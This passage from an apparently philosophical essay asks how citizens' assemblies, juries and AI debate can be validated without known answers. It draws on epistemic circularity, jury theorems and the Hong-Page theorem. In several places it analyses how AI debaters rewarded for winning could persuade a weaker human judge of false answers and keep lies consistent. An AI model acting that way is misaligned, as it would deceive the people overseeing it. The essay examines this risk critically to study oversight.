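Bondy's example of the milk is close to an older idea about knowledge. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false, a condition philosophers call sensitivity. Cohen notes that circular arguments don't meet it. For example, a guru would tell us that he is reliable even if he weren't.

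Alvin Goldman pointed out that the result depends on the kind of unreliability. If our eyes gave us random information, we would constantly contradict ourselves and soon stop trusting them, so our belief that eyesight is reliable may be sensitive after all. But if they misled us in a consistent way, we would probably never notice.

If judges in the laboratory's repeated debates had chosen between the two answers by tossing a coin, the second verdict would have matched the first about half the time, giving about 500 matches instead of 950. The record is therefore good evidence that the verdicts aren't random, but it doesn't show that judges lack a shared weakness, such as siding with whichever debater sounds more technical. A shared weakness seems the greater danger, since training encourages debaters to repeat whatever has worked on judges before. It also becomes harder to detect as the capability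 gap grows, because a more capable debater is better at keeping a false story consistent.

Sensitivity has serious problems as a general theory of knowledge. Vogel objected that it rules out things we know by induction. Suppose I posted a card a week ago and it has arrived. Most people would agree that I know it has arrived, although I would believe the same if the post office had lost it. The laboratory may therefore have knowledge even if it fails the sensitivity condition. But it can still ask whether an unreliable procedure would also have passed any test it uses.

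### Sources already in doubt

Some philosophers think the only fault of circular arguments is that they cannot persuade a doubter, and that other people can still learn from them. The usual counterexample is Roxanne, who seems to learn nothing even though nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Peter Markie, who defends a view of this kind, questions in *Easy knowledge* whether such a case is possible as Cohen presents it.

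Failure to persuade is a serious fault in a procedure that is supposed to settle public questions. Lynch and Silva say that to give someone a reason is to offer something she would recognise as a reason on her own principles. In their example, Susan trusts her eyesight, while Sally believes that she lives in a computer simulation and that everything she sees is misleading. Each can construct a perfect track record for her own way of forming beliefs, but neither record gives the other a reason to change. Lynch and Silva think that when practical decisions depend on our methods, we owe people reasons they would recognise. A city that answered critics of its citizens' assembly by citing a second assembly would not be giving them such a reason.

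Michael Bergmann thinks that circular reasoning can be faulty as well as unpersuasive, but only in some circumstances. He argues that anyone who isn't a sceptic, and who thinks that some beliefs are justified without argument, has to accept some epistemically circular beliefs. He therefore separates malignant circles from benign ones. A circle is malignant if the person seriously doubts the source, or ought to, before she forms the circular belief, and benign otherwise. In his example of a malignant circle, a juror doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy, but declares the matter settled on learning that another juror overheard Hank say that he is.

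Bondy finds the distinction unhelpful. He imagines a juror who has no doubts about Hank but wonders what reasons there are to trust him. Hank's word that he is honest still seems to give this juror no reason to believe him. Bondy also thinks it odd that a sceptic could acquire justified beliefs about his senses by becoming less reflective. Delaplante and Alexander are less sure that Hank's word counts for nothing. If you asked Hank the way to the courthouse and he said he was bad at directions, you would trust his directions less. They suggest that, by the same reasoning, his saying he was good at directions might count slightly in his favour.

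Lynch and Silva question Bergmann's assumption that doubt always undermines justification. A cautious scientist may suspend judgement about a careful experiment until someone repeats it, although her results already justify the conclusion. Hesitation alone may therefore leave a person's justification intact. But a good reason for doubt can undermine it, even in someone who ignores that reason, and Bergmann's definition covers such people. So a laboratory can't make its circular support for debate benign simply by never asking whether debate works.

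There is good reason to doubt AI debate because developers reward the debaters for persuading the judge, so training favours a false answer over a true one whenever the false answer is more persuasive. Bondy accepts that people are less trustworthy when they have a personal stake in something important, and that Hank's place in a courtroom may be enough to put his word in doubt. The same concern applies to a debater trained only to win, because its reward depends on whether the judge accepts its answer. Assemblies can also give grounds for doubt, for example if a property company chooses the speakers for a discussion of rents.

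Lenient philosophers agree with strict ones that circular support cannot justify trust in a source we have strong reason to doubt. Alston's principle applies only where there is no such reason. Cohen's *Bootstrapping* describes theories that let us trust experience without first checking it, but even on these theories, a reason to think experience unreliable defeats the justification it would otherwise give. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but replies that people seldom have such doubts. People deciding whether to rely on AI debate do have doubts about it, and more verdicts from debates cannot remove them.

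Debate rewards persuasion, which is a reason to doubt it but doesn't prove that it fails, since Irving and colleagues may be right that lying is harder than refuting a lie. We need evidence other than a particular judge's verdicts to establish whether they are right about her.

### When one source checks another

The record discussed so far consists of a source's own answers, but most real checks are only partly circular. A stick half under water looks bent, but I can run my hand along it and feel that it is straight. Although I still need my eyes to find the stick, my sense of touch isn't subject to the same illusion.

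Philosophers disagree about which track-record arguments are epistemically circular. Bondy counts one as circular only if all its premises come from the source under test. Lynch and Silva count it as circular if even one premise comes from that source and would be unjustified without it. By their definition, checking my eyesight by touch is circular if I need my eyes to read my notes. Bondy grants that other faculties can to some extent confirm what he sees, but thinks this only postpones the circularity. Delaplante and Alexander point out that any belief that all our faculties, taken together, are reliable is bound to be circular.

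Even so, a partly circular check can reveal an error, whereas Roxanne's could not. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* adds to reliabilism a requirement that a person's sources of belief cohere with one another, and claims that this solves the bootstrapping problem. A single source can sometimes partly check itself. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to trust a witness merely because he says he is reliable, but argues that it can be benign to use a rich body of his testimony critically. A lawyer can check whether his statements about the time, the weather and the other people present fit together. A debate transcript also contains more than its verdict, so a reader can search it for contradictions. She is less likely to find them if the debaters are much more capable than she is.

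Every check on a debate relies on human perception, memory and reasoning, as the judge does, but this is no worse than the same dependence throughout science. Shared dependence becomes a problem when the check has the particular weakness that made us doubt the procedure. If we suspect that debaters can talk people into false answers, a specialist who checks the judge should work out the answer before the debate, so that the debaters can't influence her answer.

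## Standards that do not require knowing the correct answer

A specialist can check a judge in this way only if she can work out the answer herself. When nobody can, we might measure the procedure by something other than how often it is right. Some theorists of democracy look at how the participants treat each other's arguments. Others still judge a procedure by its correctness, but require so little that ordinary people could see whether it meets the standard.

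### How people respond to disagreement

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, makes the most radical change. In her view, a democratic decision is legitimate, meaning that it binds the people it applies to, if it results from a fair process. The decision doesn't have to be correct, and the process doesn't even have to be one that tends to give correct decisions. It has to be politically fair, which includes treating the participants as equals, and also epistemically fair. For the second requirement she uses four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino proposed for communities of scientists:

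1. People have recognised public forums in which to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. Those who defend a claim and those who criticise it respond to each other.
3. The community has public standards for assessing claims, and people can criticise the standards too.
4. Social, political or economic power doesn't give anyone's opinions extra intellectual weight.

An observer could check much of this by attending the meetings, without knowing what the right decision was. The third condition may be the hardest to meet in politics. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* (Peter 2016) reports an objection to a similar theory: if people can reasonably disagree about what counts as evidence, a shared commitment to following the evidence may not be enough to make them all favour deliberation.

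Peter's 2008 paper defines knowledge by the process that produces it, without reference to an independent truth. She later restored accuracy as the aim of belief. She now compares deliberation to a criminal trial, where there is a correct verdict but the court cannot look it up directly. In her account, the legitimacy of the decision still depends only on how people conducted the process.

Her argument for valuing the process rests on disagreement between epistemic peers. Your peer on some question is a person you consider as likely as you are to make a mistake about it. In a case she adapts from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets £26 each and the other £28. Neither has any special reason to think that the other slipped, so both should suspend judgement. (If one of them had said £280, far more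 than the whole bill, the other could ignore it.)

Peter's minimum-wage dispute, in which you and I disagree about the effect on unemployment, has the same form on a larger scale. From here her argument runs as follows:

1. Neither of us has the authority to settle the question for the other.
2. Because we are peers, your disagreement gives me a reason to be less confident, and mine gives you one.
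3. I have this reason whether or not acting on it makes my belief more accurate. If I was right to begin with, moving towards your view takes me further from the truth, but it is still the proper response.
4. We are therefore accountable to each other as well as to the truth, and a discussion in which people respond properly has a value that doesn't reduce to its results.

If the town or country still needs a decision, a vote of all citizens is a suitable fallback, since nobody can claim to know better than the rest.

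According to Peter, most epistemologists accept the second step but explain it differently. Some treat the disagreement as one more piece of evidence, while others think it obliges us to set our original reasoning aside. A minority holds that someone who assessed the evidence correctly need not change her mind just because a peer disagrees. Another objection is that citizens are plainly not equals in knowledge. Peter replies that people can be peers on one question and not on another, and that some political questions are too broad for anyone to be an expert on them. She also suggests that strict equality may be unnecessary, as long as each side gives the other some credibility.

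The third step is the weakest. It shows that responding to a peer can be right even when it makes a particular belief less accurate, but this is true of any good rule for handling evidence. A doctor should usually believe a reliable blood test, even though it is sometimes wrong. We value this rule because following it generally leads to the truth. We may value listening to peers for the same reason, and if so, its value still depends on accuracy.

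The notion of a peer also reintroduces reliability. I take your disagreement seriously because I think you are as likely to be right as I am, and I would not if I thought you had always been wrong about wages. Peter needs less than a track record, since it may be enough that neither of us has grounds for claiming to be more reliable. But two people can be equally unreliable, and a whole profession can be unreliable too. The 2016 survey describes how doctors may prescribe a treatment because they have seen colleagues prescribe it, which makes the treatment look even better to the next doctor. A few early mistakes can spread this way, even though each doctor had some reason to trust the others.

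The argument is hard to apply to AI debate. The judge and the debaters are not peers if the debaters know much more than she does. Two copies of one AI system are equally capable, but each is rewarded for winning, so they may disagree in order to win rather than because each examined the evidence carefully and reached a different conclusion.

### Better than random

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, objects to theories that rest democracy on fairness alone. A coin toss is also fair, since everyone is equally unable to influence the result. If fairness were all that mattered, we could hold the campaign as usual and replace the vote with a coin toss. Hardly anyone would accept this, and he thinks this is probably because we expect people's opinions to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a coin toss. Peter replies that deliberation has purposes besides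 choosing an option. People also learn from each other what the problems are and what could be done about them, and continued dissent can reveal faults in a policy after its adoption. This is a good reply to the coin-toss objection, but it is hard to say what people have learned without asking whether their new beliefs are true.

Estlund therefore keeps a limited role for correctness in his theory, which he illustrates with the jury trial. If a properly conducted trial acquits someone, nobody may take private revenge on him, and if it convicts him, the jailer may not let him go. Within limits, these duties hold even if the verdict is wrong, but they would not hold if the court picked its verdicts at random. The authority of a verdict thus depends on the tendency of trials to get things right, and Estlund thinks the same is true of democratic laws.

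He accepts that some experts might make more accurate decisions than a democracy, but he regards it as a fallacy to conclude that they should be in charge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. In his view, the case for a procedure must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The view that one race has a right to rule the others doesn't qualify, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Otherwise a government could impose Catholic doctrine on atheists if Catholicism happened to be true.

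Even the claim that democracy does "better than random" needs support. Estlund points out that a group can easily do worse than a coin flip. A society with systematically racist views, for example, could get nearly every decision involving race wrong. To argue that democracy does better than random, he starts with an imaginary discussion in which everybody has equal time and power, aims at the common good and can recognise a good argument. Such a group would tend to reach correct conclusions, though it could still make mistakes. Real politics is nothing like this, and he doesn't recommend copying the ideal feature by feature. If one side threatens violence, a counter-threat from the other may bring the result closer to what the ideal discussion would have produced. But this advice is hard to follow without some idea of what the ideal discussion would have concluded.

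He also uses a list of outcomes that are bad by anyone's standards, which he calls "primary bads". Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer (2017), in *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making*, give war, famine and genocide as examples. People who disagree about what makes a tax system just can still agree that a famine is a disaster, and can judge a form of government by whether it avoids such outcomes.

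Peter objects that Estlund still relies on an outside authority to identify the procedure that finds the truth most often. The qualified points of view would then belong to people who either know which procedure that is or defer to those who do, which would revive the authority dilemma.

The best answer is that recognising a disaster is much easier than knowing how to prevent it. Anyone can see that people are starving without knowing what the government should have done about grain prices two years earlier. Citizens can therefore know enough to compare forms of government without knowing enough to do without them. The economist Amartya Sen reasons this way when he argues that democratic institutions, and a free press in particular, can prevent famines. Peter herself accepts that a theorem about majority voting can support democracy without reviving the dilemma, provided that the argument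 starts from a situation where nobody knows the correct decision. Estlund should then be able to use other arguments about how a procedure works on the same terms.

Primary bads, however, give us few answers against which to check a procedure. Gaus objected that people can reasonably disagree about what causes them and whether they are unjust. A famine may follow a drought, a blockade or a foolish law, and only the law clearly counts against the procedure that produced it. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer add that an ordinary decision affects such disasters so slightly and indirectly that nobody could detect the effect. A parliament might also avoid famine for a century and still be bad at designing pensions. To infer from its record on famine that it is good at pensions, we would have to assume that both tasks require the same qualities.

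A similar approach to AI debate would count unmistakable failures, such as power cuts caused by advice a judge had approved. This outside check would work even if the judge had understood little of the debate. But it would detect failures only after the harm had happened, and people want to supervise capable AI systems largely to prevent such harm.

### Whether the reasons support the conclusion

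A way to avoid waiting for the consequences is to assess the arguments themselves. Political scientists already do something like this with the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for coding speeches in parliaments and elsewhere. One of its measures is the level of justification, which has four grades. Applied to a proposal to tax men and women separately, they might look like this:

| Grade | What the speaker gives | Illustration |
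|---|---|---|
| 0 | A demand with no reason | "We should tax men and women separately." |
| 1 | A reason, but no link to the demand | "We should do it, because some women suffer abuse at home." |
| 2 | A reason and a link | "It would give abused women the courage to leave." |
| 3 | At least two complete justifications | "It would help abused women to leave, and it would let couples keep their incomes private." |

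The illustration for grade 2 follows a real speech in the British parliament, which the designers of the index use as an example of a complete justification. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer think it is actually a weak one. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Women who suffer abuse at home sometimes find it hard to leave.
2. Separate taxation encourages them to leave.
3. Therefore the state should tax men and women separately.

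The speaker obviously also assumes that it is good to help these women leave, so they add that premise on her behalf. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because separate taxation might help very few women or do serious damage in some other way.

The speech uses the argument from consequences, which recommends an action because of its good effects. This is an argument scheme, a common pattern of reasoning with characteristic weaknesses. We can test it by asking how large the good effects would be, what other effects the action would have, and whether these are bad enough to outweigh the benefits. The speaker answers none of these questions. Someone who made two arguments of the same quality would still receive the top grade, because grades 2 and 3 differ only in the number of arguments.

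Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer want to supplement the counting with a test of whether the justifications are good. The researcher first reconstructs the argument as the speaker meant it, adding unstated premises only if the speaker was relying on them. She then asks how strong the argument's scheme, or general pattern, is and how well the speaker has used it. A deductive argument is either valid or invalid, but other arguments can be better or worse. An argument from expert opinion is fairly strong if the expert is likely to be right and likely to be honest. The argument from waste, that we have spent too much to stop now, is usually weak however carefully someone presents it. Logicians have catalogued about sixty schemes with test questions for each, although Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer admit that there is no natural scale for comparing them.

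A researcher can apply this method as soon as a group has made its decision, and people who disagree about justice can use it together. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer consider adequate support necessary for tracking the truth. In their view, a group that gives no reasons, or bad ones, may still make the correct decision, but only by luck. This is plausible for groups that decide by discussion but less obviously true of voting. A majority could be reliable even if its members explained their votes badly, just as an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is in danger before she can say why. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer reply that voters who are right more often than chance must be reasoning somehow. That may be so, but voters may not express their reasoning in a form that a researcher can score.

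They are clear that adequate support is not sufficient. "All men are immortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is immortal" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. They deliberately leave the truth of the premises out of the test, because checking it would bring back the disputes about what is correct. As a partial remedy, they suggest looking for speakers who rely on contradictory premises in different arguments, and examining the reasons speakers give for their premises. These checks would expose many false premises, but not a set of false premises that are consistent with one another.

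Siscoe's *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection* questions whether better reasons lead to truer beliefs. He imagines a democracy whose citizens deliberate well while a demon deceives their senses. They have excellent reasons for their political beliefs, but most of those beliefs are false. Defenders of deliberation could answer that they are only making a claim about the actual world, but Siscoe doubts they would be content with a defence that depends on which world we live in. That defence should be enough for a city choosing how to make its decisions, but the city still needs evidence that well-supported conclusions are more often true in the actual world. The obvious way to get this evidence is to compare some of those conclusions with correct answers from another source.

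The scorer also needs to know the subject well. Anyone can see that the speech on taxation ignores side effects, but saying which ones matter takes some knowledge of taxation. A judge may give an AI debater's argument full marks even though it omits a consideration she has never heard of. The opposing debater is supposed to point out the omission, so the score's reliability depends on whether the opponent is willing and able to do so and whether the judge can understand the reply.

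### A bridge built on good arguments

In Peter's example of a bridge, everyone accepts the town engineer's expertise, so Peter's theory leaves the matter to the engineer. In a harder case, the town has several engineers who disagree about whether the riverbed will bear the weight. They publish their calculations, the residents question them, and everyone takes criticism seriously. Nobody can find a mistake, and the town votes to build. But all the engineers used a soil survey that the contractor had falsified, and the bridge collapses in its first winter.

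By Peter's standard, the residents may have done everything right, and she accepts that deliberation can have value even when it makes people's beliefs less accurate. The winning argument might also pass the test of adequate support, since its only fault was a false premise. Estlund could say that the decision had authority, as a mistaken jury's verdict does, and that one collapse doesn't show that the procedure is no better than random. But a procedure that was right about bridges 60% of the time would be clearly better than random and still far too unreliable to decide whether a bridge is safe to drive across.

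A fair hearing, honest replies and a vote gave the residents who voted against the bridge good reasons to accept the decision and pay their share of the cost. We can check that the town provided these without knowing how the bridge will turn out. The argument against validation doesn't apply here, because these reasons don't include a claim that the town is usually right. The same is true of questions about values on which people remain divided, such as how much unemployment is acceptable in return for better pay. The minimum-wage dispute is partly about such values, but it is also about whether unemployment will rise, which is a factual question like how strong a riverbed is.

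Judging a procedure by its conduct doesn't always favour deliberation either. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose argument Peter summarises, holds that it is unjust for an incompetent body to make decisions that seriously affect people's lives, even if it happens to decide well. By this principle, we must ask whether the residents were competent to choose between the engineers. That seems hard to answer without knowing roughly how often people like them are right about bridges.

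For factual questions, then, these other standards mostly don't address what people want to know, which is whether the answer is correct. A fair meeting doesn't show that the bridge will stand. Most of the questions people want AI debate to answer are similar. A company that asks whether its software has a security flaw has no losing voters to reconcile to the result, and an attacker can exploit the flaw however well the debaters behaved. Some proofs about debate define the correct answer by human judgements, but that wouldn't help the company much if the humans had missed the flaw. A fair exchange and good support for the verdict are useful to the company only if they make the verdict more likely to be correct, and it would still need evidence that they do.

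## Theorems about group judgment and what they assume

A mathematical proof might provide this evidence without an answer key, as it does for the fair coin. Mathematicians have derived more encouraging figures for groups from assumptions about their members. If we could establish those assumptions without knowing the correct answers, the first premise of the argument against validation would be false.

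### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem has two premises:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than ½.
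- **Independence:** learning that some voters are right doesn't change the probability that the others are.

If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with group size and approaches 1 (counting only groups of odd size, to avoid ties).

With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the group does better than any of its members. If *p* is 0.4, it comes to 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, and the group does worse.

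The voting rule is the same in both cases, so whether the mathematics counts for or against it depends on *p*, which we have to find out in some other way. Estlund thought nobody could publicly establish this number without independent access to the truth. Its value matters more as groups get larger. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters with a competence of 0.51 would reach the correct majority decision with probability 0.99999999987. With a competence of 0.49, they would reach the wrong decision with the same probability.

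Real voters also differ in competence. According to a later survey, Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as a group grows, if average competence settles above ½. But that chance may fall along the way, because new members may be less competent than the old ones.

### Votes that go wrong together

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never talk to each other, but they all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. If one economist wrongly rules out a recession, the others probably have too. Shared theories can also make votes dependent, as can anything else that affects several people's judgement,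 even the weather.

Following an opinion leader can also make a group much less reliable. Suppose that each voter has a competence *p* of 0.6, but that with some fixed probability she ignores her own opinion and votes with a leader who is no more competent than she is. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows only if this probability is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which here is one in six. Above that level, a large majority almost always votes as the leader does, so a million voters are right about 60% of the time, just like the leader.

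A panel of judges in an AI debate has a similar weakness, because they all read the same transcript, which the debaters wrote to influence them. If a clever false argument reduces each judge's chance of being right to 40%, replacing one judge with a panel of 101 raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 60% to about 98%.

### Why the premises are hard to justify together

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, explains that whether a premise is justified depends on which notion of probability we use, and that no notion justifies both premises at once. For example, we could hold fixed everything that influences more than one voter, including the evidence and any discussion. Votes would then plausibly be independent, because only private matters would vary, such as who slept badly, but the theorem's other premise would not be justified.

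If we consider a single trial and hold its evidence fixed, independence is a reasonable assumption. But competence now means the judges' chance of being right in that trial, which will be low if the evidence is misleading, for example because an innocent man has confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests guilt and that nearly all the judges will vote to convict. Their competence is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if he is innocent, so she can't tell how competent they are without knowing whether he did it. Dietrich concludes that checking competence on a particular problem may be even harder than finding the answer.

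If we instead ask about a trial drawn at random from all criminal trials, competence is plausible, because misleading evidence is the exception. But independence fails, because the evidence varies from trial to trial. If we learn that 99 judges got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so a hundredth judge probably got it wrong too.

Dietrich adds that people are unlikely to stay worse than random for long, because anyone who notices that she is usually wrong can reverse all her judgements. But she can notice this only if she finds out which of her answers were wrong, and a judge of AI debates may never find this out if nobody can check the answers.

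Competence can also depend on which answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel deciding whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence probably also fits nearby figures, so most members may well reject the claim. If the claim were false, the panel would nearly always be right. The accuracy of a debate about whether a program has one particular flaw may depend just as much on whether the flaw exists.

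### Larger groups without infallibility

Dietrich and Spiekermann repair the theorem in two ways. They hold the shared influences fixed, which makes independence plausible, and they weaken the competence premise so that voters may be worse than random on some problems, as long as such problems are not too common. Specifically, for every amount *e*, a competence of ½ + *e* must be at least as probable as a competence of ½ − *e*. For example, problems on which each voter has a 0.7 chance of being right must be at least as common as problems on which she has a 0.3 chance.

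Under these premises, a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, but its reliability approaches certainty only if every problem is easy, meaning that competence on it is above ½. A very large group gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, accuracy approaches 80% as the group grows.

The condition on pairs matters. In another of their examples, half the problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only about half the time, because it gets almost every difficult problem wrong. If competence on the difficult problems were 0.51, the same group would almost always be right.

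Some critics say that nobody knows how competent voters are. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in their survey that we don't need exact figures, only inequalities such as "competence is above ½". That is true and will often be enough, but telling a competence of 0.49 from one of 0.51 would take thousands of answers that somebody had marked as right or wrong.

Applied to AI debate, the repaired theorem implies that a huge panel of equally competent judges would nearly always be right when a debate leaves each judge more likely to be right than wrong, and nearly always wrong when it leaves each judge more likely to be wrong. By claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie, Irving and colleagues in effect predict that such misleading debates will be rare. The theorem can't confirm this prediction, because the panel's accuracy depends on it being true.

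### Estimating competence from the votes

We might hope to learn how competent the voters are from the votes themselves. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, compare two juries that find Jack guilty of murdering Jill. A jury of 10 is unanimous, while a jury of 100 divides 56 to 44. Suppose we know that each juror has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right, whether Jack is guilty or innocent. If guilt and innocence were initially equally likely, the odds of guilt after the vote are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of the winning margin. The margin is 10 votes in the small jury and 12 in the large one, so the divided jury is stronger evidence of guilt. This seems wrong, because the unanimous vote suggests that the case was easy, and the close vote suggests that it was hard.

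Romeijn and Atkinson therefore treat competence as unknown. They first assume that every value from ½ to 1 is equally likely, then use the votes to update their estimates of both competence and guilt. The probability of guilt is now 0.9995 after the unanimous vote and only 0.8839 after the divided one. If a jury grew without limit while its margin stayed at 12, the probability would fall back towards ½. The calculation still assumes that the jurors vote independently, and Romeijn and Atkinson acknowledge that unanimity in a small jury might just be "mindless groupthink".

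The crucial assumption is that competence can't be below ½. If we regarded every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the votes wouldn't be evidence about Jack's guilt. Ten votes for guilt are as likely from good jurors judging a guilty man as from equally bad jurors judging an innocent one, so the probability of guilt would stay at ½. If we instead allowed a one-in-five chance that the jurors are worse than random in this case, and spread that chance evenly over the values below ½, we could never be more than 80% sure of Jack's guilt, even if ten million jurors agreed. The votes can show that the jurors aren't guessing, but we need some other reason to think that they lean towards the truth. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement also need to rule out judges who are worse than random.

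### Problem solvers who recognise a better answer

Jury theorems account for deliberation only through its effect on their premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually makes people more competent because they share what they know, although it can also spread misleading evidence or give influence to a bad leader. The theorems don't describe how people solve a problem together.

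A theorem that Hong and Page (2004) proved in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* comes closer. Their example is an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either twenty of the top scorers or twenty at random. They identify conditions under which the random group does better, and sum up their result as "diversity trumps ability".

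In their model, each possible solution to a problem, such as a design for an engine, has a value. A person starts with one design and looks for improvements in her own way until she gets stuck. Somebody else can then continue from there, and the group stops when nobody can improve the design any further. The main assumptions are:

1. Nobody ever ends up with a worse design than the one she started with.
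2. Nobody can reach the best design from every starting point.
3. For every design except the best, somebody can find an improvement.
4. One type of problem solver does better on average than all the others.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example, which we can simplify to two people:

| Design | Value | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
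| A | 0.25 | moves to B | is stuck |
| B | 0.50 | is stuck | moves to C |
| C | 0.75 | moves to D | is stuck |
| D | 1.00 | stays | stays |

If every starting design is equally likely, Ann and Ben working alone reach average values of 0.75 and about 0.69, respectively. Adding a second Ann wouldn't help, because both would get stuck at B. But Ann and Ben together always reach D. If they start from A, Ann moves to B, Ben moves to C, and then Ann moves to D.

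The general proof uses the same idea. For every design except the best, a large enough random group will almost certainly include somebody who can improve on it, so the group finds the best one. If the pool of applicants is also large enough, the top performers will all be copies of the best type, who sometimes gets stuck on a worse design.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the top performers were similar but not identical. The problem solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points for high values, on a scale from 0 to 100, and differed in how far ahead they looked. In one set of 50 trials, the group of the ten best performers reached an average value of 92.56, while a group of ten chosen at random reached 94.53.

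The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that cognitive diversity makes democracies better at reaching good decisions, and according to Romaniega, Hong and Page's theorem is the cornerstone of her proposal for an "Open Democracy". The jurors in *12 Angry Men* behave much like Hong and Page's problem solvers. When one juror has nothing more to offer, another brings up the knife or the marks on the witness's nose, and the rest recognize this as progress.

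The most important assumption for validation is that nobody ever makes things worse. When Ben moves from B to C, he compares the two designs and correctly judges that C is better. Nobody in the model knows in advance where the best design is, but everybody recognises an improvement. This may be realistic for engines, because engineers can measure their efficiency. But nobody can test a pension reform that way, and sceptics about deliberation doubt precisely that people can recognise the better policy.

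A single mistaken comparison can stop the group from succeeding. Suppose Dan joins the group and wrongly thinks B is better than C. They take turns in the order Ben, Dan, Ann, starting from B. Ben moves to C, Dan moves back to B, Ann is stuck there, and Ben moves to C again, so they never reach D.

In AI debate, the judge has to make such comparisons, and she may know far less than the debaters who propose the answers. It doesn't help for one debater to find the best answer if the other can persuade her that a worse one is better.

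### Critics and defenders of the diversity theorem

Most of the published dispute has been about whether the theorem shows anything about diversity. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. Romaniega argues that the group needs someone who is more able at the points where the others get stuck, not diversity as such. He also objects to the identical copies in the proof, and he proves a rival theorem without them, on assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability trumps diversity. In his view, the original assumptions are also implausible for politics, since they imply that everyone in the random group always agrees on the correct solution.

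Hong and Page partly answer the complaint about copies by saying that the top performers are identical only in the simplified version of the proof and merely similar in a more general one. Romaniega cites replies to Thompson by Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019) that he says had gone unanswered, and reports that her critics have focused on the simulations. But Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models and found them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that the models don't provide reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

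Even if the defenders are right about diversity, the theorem still assumes that group members can recognise a better solution. A defender of deliberation could reply that people only need to see which proposal is supported by better reasons. This assumption is more realistic, but we would again need evidence that proposals supported by better reasons tend to be better solutions.

### Checking the premises instead of the answers

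These theorems are still useful for validation because they replace the question of whether a procedure's answers are correct with questions about its participants, some of which are easier to answer. Without knowing the right policy on rents, a city can find out whether the members of its citizens' assembly all rely on the same briefing and how often they simply follow one leader. If they follow the leader more than half the time, a very large assembly will be no more reliable than its leader, however competent the other members are. The city can then conclude that Condorcet's argument fails for its assembly.

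Showing that such an argument succeeds is harder, because it requires evidence that the members are competent. The city could test members individually, which might be easier than testing the whole assembly. But it would still need questions with known answers, and it would have to assume that members do about as well on the questions the assembly discusses.

The assumption that people recognise improvements is easiest to justify in fields like engineering, where testing a solution can be much easier than finding one. Hong and Page's theorem may help an engine maker decide whom to hire, but the company doesn't need the theorem to judge its engines, because it can test them.

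## Proofs about AI debate and what they assume about the judge

In mathematics and engineering, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Computer scientists have built a theory around this, in which a verifier with little computing power checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Researchers have adapted the theory to AI debate and proved that, under certain conditions, the honest side wins.

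### Checking a product without working it out

Suppose that a computer multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports that the product is C. Repeating the work by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, is much cheaper:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column *r* of zeros and ones.
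2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Accept C if steps 2 and 3 give the same column of numbers, and reject it otherwise.

This takes about three million multiplications. The two columns always match if C is correct, and match at most half the time if it is wrong. Suppose, in a smaller case, that one row of the correct product is (43, 50) and the computer reports (43, 51). Multiplying by *r* adds up the numbers in the row for which the coin gave a one. If the second toss gave a zero, the sum leaves out the wrong number and the columns match, but if it gave a one, they differ by 1. When a row contains several errors, they can cancel out for some tosses. But if the other tosses stay the same, changing the toss for one wrong number always changes the difference between the correct and reported sums, so at most one result of that toss can make the sums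 match.

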